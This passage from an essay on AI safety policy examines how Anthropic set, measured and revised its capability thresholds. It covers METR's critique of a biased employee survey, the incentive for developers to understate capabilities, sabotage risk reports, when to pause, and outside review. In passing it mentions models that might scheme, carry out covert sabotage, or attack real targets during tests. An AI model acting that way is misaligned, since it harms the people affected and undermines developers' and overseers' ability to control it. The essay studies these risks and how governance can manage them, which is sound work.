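The affirmative case had to explain how Anthropic had reduced misalignment risks "to acceptable levels", a weaker standard than worst-case assurance because Anthropic decided what was acceptable. But it put the burden of proof on the developer, and so did the policy's rule for doubtful cases. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

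Anthropic could at first easily show that a model was unable to replace a researcher, because the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By the time of Opus 4.6, models did so well on most of the automated tests that the results no longer settled the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey's title mentioned the safety level that the answers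 would help to rule in or out, and one table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 participants gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

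Following up on only one kind of answer introduces a bias even if everyone is honest. Suppose 20 people take a survey, half of them think the model has crossed the threshold, and two people on each side misread the question. The first count is 10 to 10, because the mistakes cancel. If the company then talks only to those who answered yes, it finds the two mistaken yes answers but not the two mistaken no answers, and the yes count falls to eight.

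METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of evidence that wasn't in Anthropic's report. It had run its own tests, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR was judging the level of risk, which is slightly different from whether the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's answers to both questions depended on the survey. An outside judge applying the rule for doubtful cases in February might well have required an affirmative case.

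METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five employees, and Anthropic gave METR the information it needed to criticise the survey. The survey's design was probably careless rather than dishonest. But METR thought that several features of the survey, including the title, the wording of the table and the selective follow-up, might make the model look less capable. One would expect such features if the designers hoped for a particular answer without quite noticing.

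### Why the threshold moved

Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing its thresholds. One was the argument about competition that also led it to drop its commitment to pause. Another was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous to measure. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed a threshold. It had also come to think that prescribing specific controls for future models was too rigid.

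Karnofsky said that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, for research or for weapons, could have been extremely damaging, because Anthropic's old policy would then have required the company to slow down or stop alone, which he saw as having little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Williams and Freund likewise describe a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

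This is unusually direct evidence from someone who worked on the policy. It applies to any worst-case requirement that a developer administers itself, because the developer has more to lose from measuring honestly as a halt becomes more certain.

Karnofsky's account explains the change at the higher threshold better than the loss of the lower one. Crossing the lower threshold would not have required a halt if Anthropic could make the case. It already had the necessary security, and in February it rated the risk from misalignment as very low, so it could probably have made the case for Opus 4.6. Making it for later models would have been harder. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

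Version 3.0 partly filled the gap below the new research threshold by adding a category for sabotage, which applies once a model has enough access and ability to make serious sabotage plausible. Some models would enter this category before they could replace a junior researcher. But Anthropic promises only to describe these models' capabilities and behaviour, how it monitors them, and the remaining risk. It recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage, and it expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

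The old affirmative case had to conclude that the risk was acceptable, whereas a Risk Report can reach any conclusion. Karnofsky considers this an advantage because people can assess a model more honestly if no severe penalty follows. He is probably right about the honesty, but without a severe penalty, a candid report may change nothing.

Critics suspect the timing was convenient. *joanv's shortform* points out that Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to show that this model could not replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, it had said how difficult that was becoming to show for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth.

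The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, so Mythos Preview cannot have been the original reason for it, though the model could still have affected when the company acted.

The answers to the four questions are mixed. Anthropic set the lower threshold almost a year before replacing it, which counts in its favour. But it removed the threshold when a model was close to reaching it, citing competition and measurement rather than new evidence that a model able to do a junior researcher's job was less dangerous than it had thought. The change therefore looks like a response to the drawbacks of stopping. Its legitimacy depends on whether Anthropic stopping alone would also have harmed the public, as Anthropic argues, or would have harmed only Anthropic.

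Karnofsky generally thinks safety goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The old goals came from asking what would make the risk low, and some turned out to be far out of reach. His approach may well lead a company to do more safety work. But using it to set an assurance threshold rules out a halt from the start, because a company would never adopt a standard it could not meet in time.

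### A threshold that is hard to measure

Anthropic soon revised the new threshold as well. In April, it clarified that AI had to double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. Under the July version, models would also cross the threshold if they could replace the company's entire research staff. A model could meet this condition without meeting the doubling one, so not every revision made the threshold harder to reach.

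Under the July version, Anthropic also would not count it as a doubling if AI progress stayed constant only because AI was doing much of the work. The pace has to be double both what the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed significantly.

In one of Anthropic's examples, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace means growing about 81-fold. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth to threefold, but AI systems doing research bring it back to ninefold. Since 9 is 3 squared, progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the model has not met the doubling test because growth is still below 81-fold.

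Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect AI progress feeding on itself, and a steady trend may simply continue. That makes sense if the danger is sudden acceleration, but less sense if the danger is scheming, because the models would do the same share of the research and have the same opportunities for sabotage whether the overall pace was ninefold or 81-fold. METR raises the related problem that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI carried out all the experiments and engineering while people chose the research direction.

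Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to make measurable. This is a fair defence of the revisions, but a vague threshold also gives a company more room to decide that its own model is below it. thezvi expects frontier companies to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it and seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made reasonable decisions about releases so far. If he is right, the companies' judgement protects the public, and the written threshold adds little.

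### Pausing early or late

People who want a halt have the opposite incentive. A low threshold would bring the halt sooner, so they may be too quick to accept evidence that a moderately capable model is dangerous. A campaigner who proposes a threshold just below the next model every year, whatever researchers have learned, is choosing the threshold for its effect. The MIRI draft is at least explicit about doing this, since it sets computing limits below the scale that companies had already reached and states that its purpose is to stop them.

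There are also good arguments for an early threshold. If models are not yet dangerous, a halt means giving up only a modest improvement over systems that people can keep using. An early halt also leaves a wider safety margin in case capabilities jump unexpectedly, and it is easier to enforce before anyone has built a dangerous model.

Others, including the researcher Carl Shulman, would save the pause for later. Shulman has argued that if people are willing to pause only for a limited time, pausing will gain them much more once models are more capable. A voluntary pause now might use up that willingness before it matters most. He would look more favourably on a binding agreement among the great powers.

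Suppose that a month of halt later is *k* times as productive for safety research as a month now, because better models help with the work, and that a catastrophe has probability *d* of happening before the later halt begins. If the total length of the halt is fixed, waiting is better than halting now when *k*(1 − *d*) is greater than 1. If later months are three times as productive, waiting is better as long as *d* is below two-thirds, but if they are only 1.5 times as productive, *d* has to be below one-third.

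Campaigners for an early pause reject the idea of a fixed number of months. They think a pause would become more popular as people became familiar with it, and that nobody can time a political demand perfectly. They argue that people have to start asking now to get a pause in several years. Their opponents worry that asking too early will alienate people who might have supported a later pause. A conditional requirement is partly a compromise between the two sides, because campaigners can ask for it immediately and it does not stop anyone until a model reaches the threshold.

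The value of *d* depends on whether AI becomes dangerous before or after it becomes very useful for research. Some sceptics of an early pause argued that models were improving faster at coding and mathematics than they were becoming more misaligned or better at covert sabotage. They therefore expected AI to double the pace of research before it posed a serious danger, unless misalignment and the ability to hide it both jumped suddenly. An opponent replied that the harmlessness of current models is little evidence that a model capable of that much research would also be harmless.

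Evidence from 2026 supports both views. Automated researchers outperformed people at reducing measurable faults, but models also attacked real targets during tests. According to Axios, Anthropic also said in its August report that it was seeing signs of acceleration in models' ability to carry out automated research. Models may be becoming useful and dangerous at about the same time, which would make it hard to carry out a plan that relies on them becoming useful well before they become dangerous.

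### Making the threshold harder to move

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. An outside judge has no product to protect, and METR, an outside evaluator, found problems that Anthropic's own reviewers had apparently let through.

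Outside review takes time. METR began its review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the finished versions on 27 April. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic had been using a much stronger model internally since February. An outside reviewer with the power to stop development would have to work faster, or the company would have to wait for its decision.

Independence is also hard to arrange when the developer controls the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, and it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but, according to thezvi, did not. Karnofsky has said that the threshold for compulsory outside review should ideally be lower, and that it is so high partly because the company ran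 short of time to refine it.

A safety margin puts the trigger well below the level that people fear. Small errors and a little wishful thinking then do less damage, because a dangerous model goes undetected only if the company is wrong by more than the margin. But the margin also brings the halt forward. At growth of 35-fold a year, the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy equaled about six months of progress, so a company could have to stop half a year before its models became dangerous. It would also have less evidence of danger to show its investors, which could increase the pressure to abandon the margin.

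The margin also has to last through the pause. Other companies may find better training methods, and users may find ways to get more out of models that are already public. Developers could keep testing the strongest existing models during a halt and withdraw any that became too capable, except those whose weights had been released for anyone to download.

Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a company from writing it around a particular model, but early definitions are often poor. In 2023, Anthropic planned to require its stronger safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own. By October 2024, it had concluded that this level of ability did not justify them, and it made the threshold a checkpoint that prompted further tests. If that judgement was correct, a rule that nobody could change would have imposed the safeguards for little benefit.

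A better rule might allow changes but delay them. If a higher threshold applied only to models whose training began at least six months after the announcement, a company could correct a mistake without exempting the model it was about to release. The company would sometimes have to spend months obeying a rule that everybody thought was wrong. thezvi thinks companies should accept some real drawbacks like this, and should need much better reasons than they do now to relax a rule in response to a pending event.

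The last option is to attach lighter duties to lower levels of capability. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might sensibly trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards. Tarn might have to publish a sabotage report when its models could do a third of a junior researcher's work, and let in outside evaluators when the models could do two-thirds. It would need worst-case assurance only when they could replace a whole team. Tarn would have little reason to lie about reaching the early steps, because each would add only a light duty. If it had reported one-third in March and two-thirds in June, it would also find it awkward to claim in September that its models were of little use for research.

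Such a ladder takes staff time, and a legislature might decide that the lower rungs were enough protection and never add the top one. If it did add the top rung, most of the incentive to understate a model's abilities would return there, because reaching that rung would stop development. Tarn could reasonably measure its own models on the lower rungs, but an outsider should decide whether it has reached the top.
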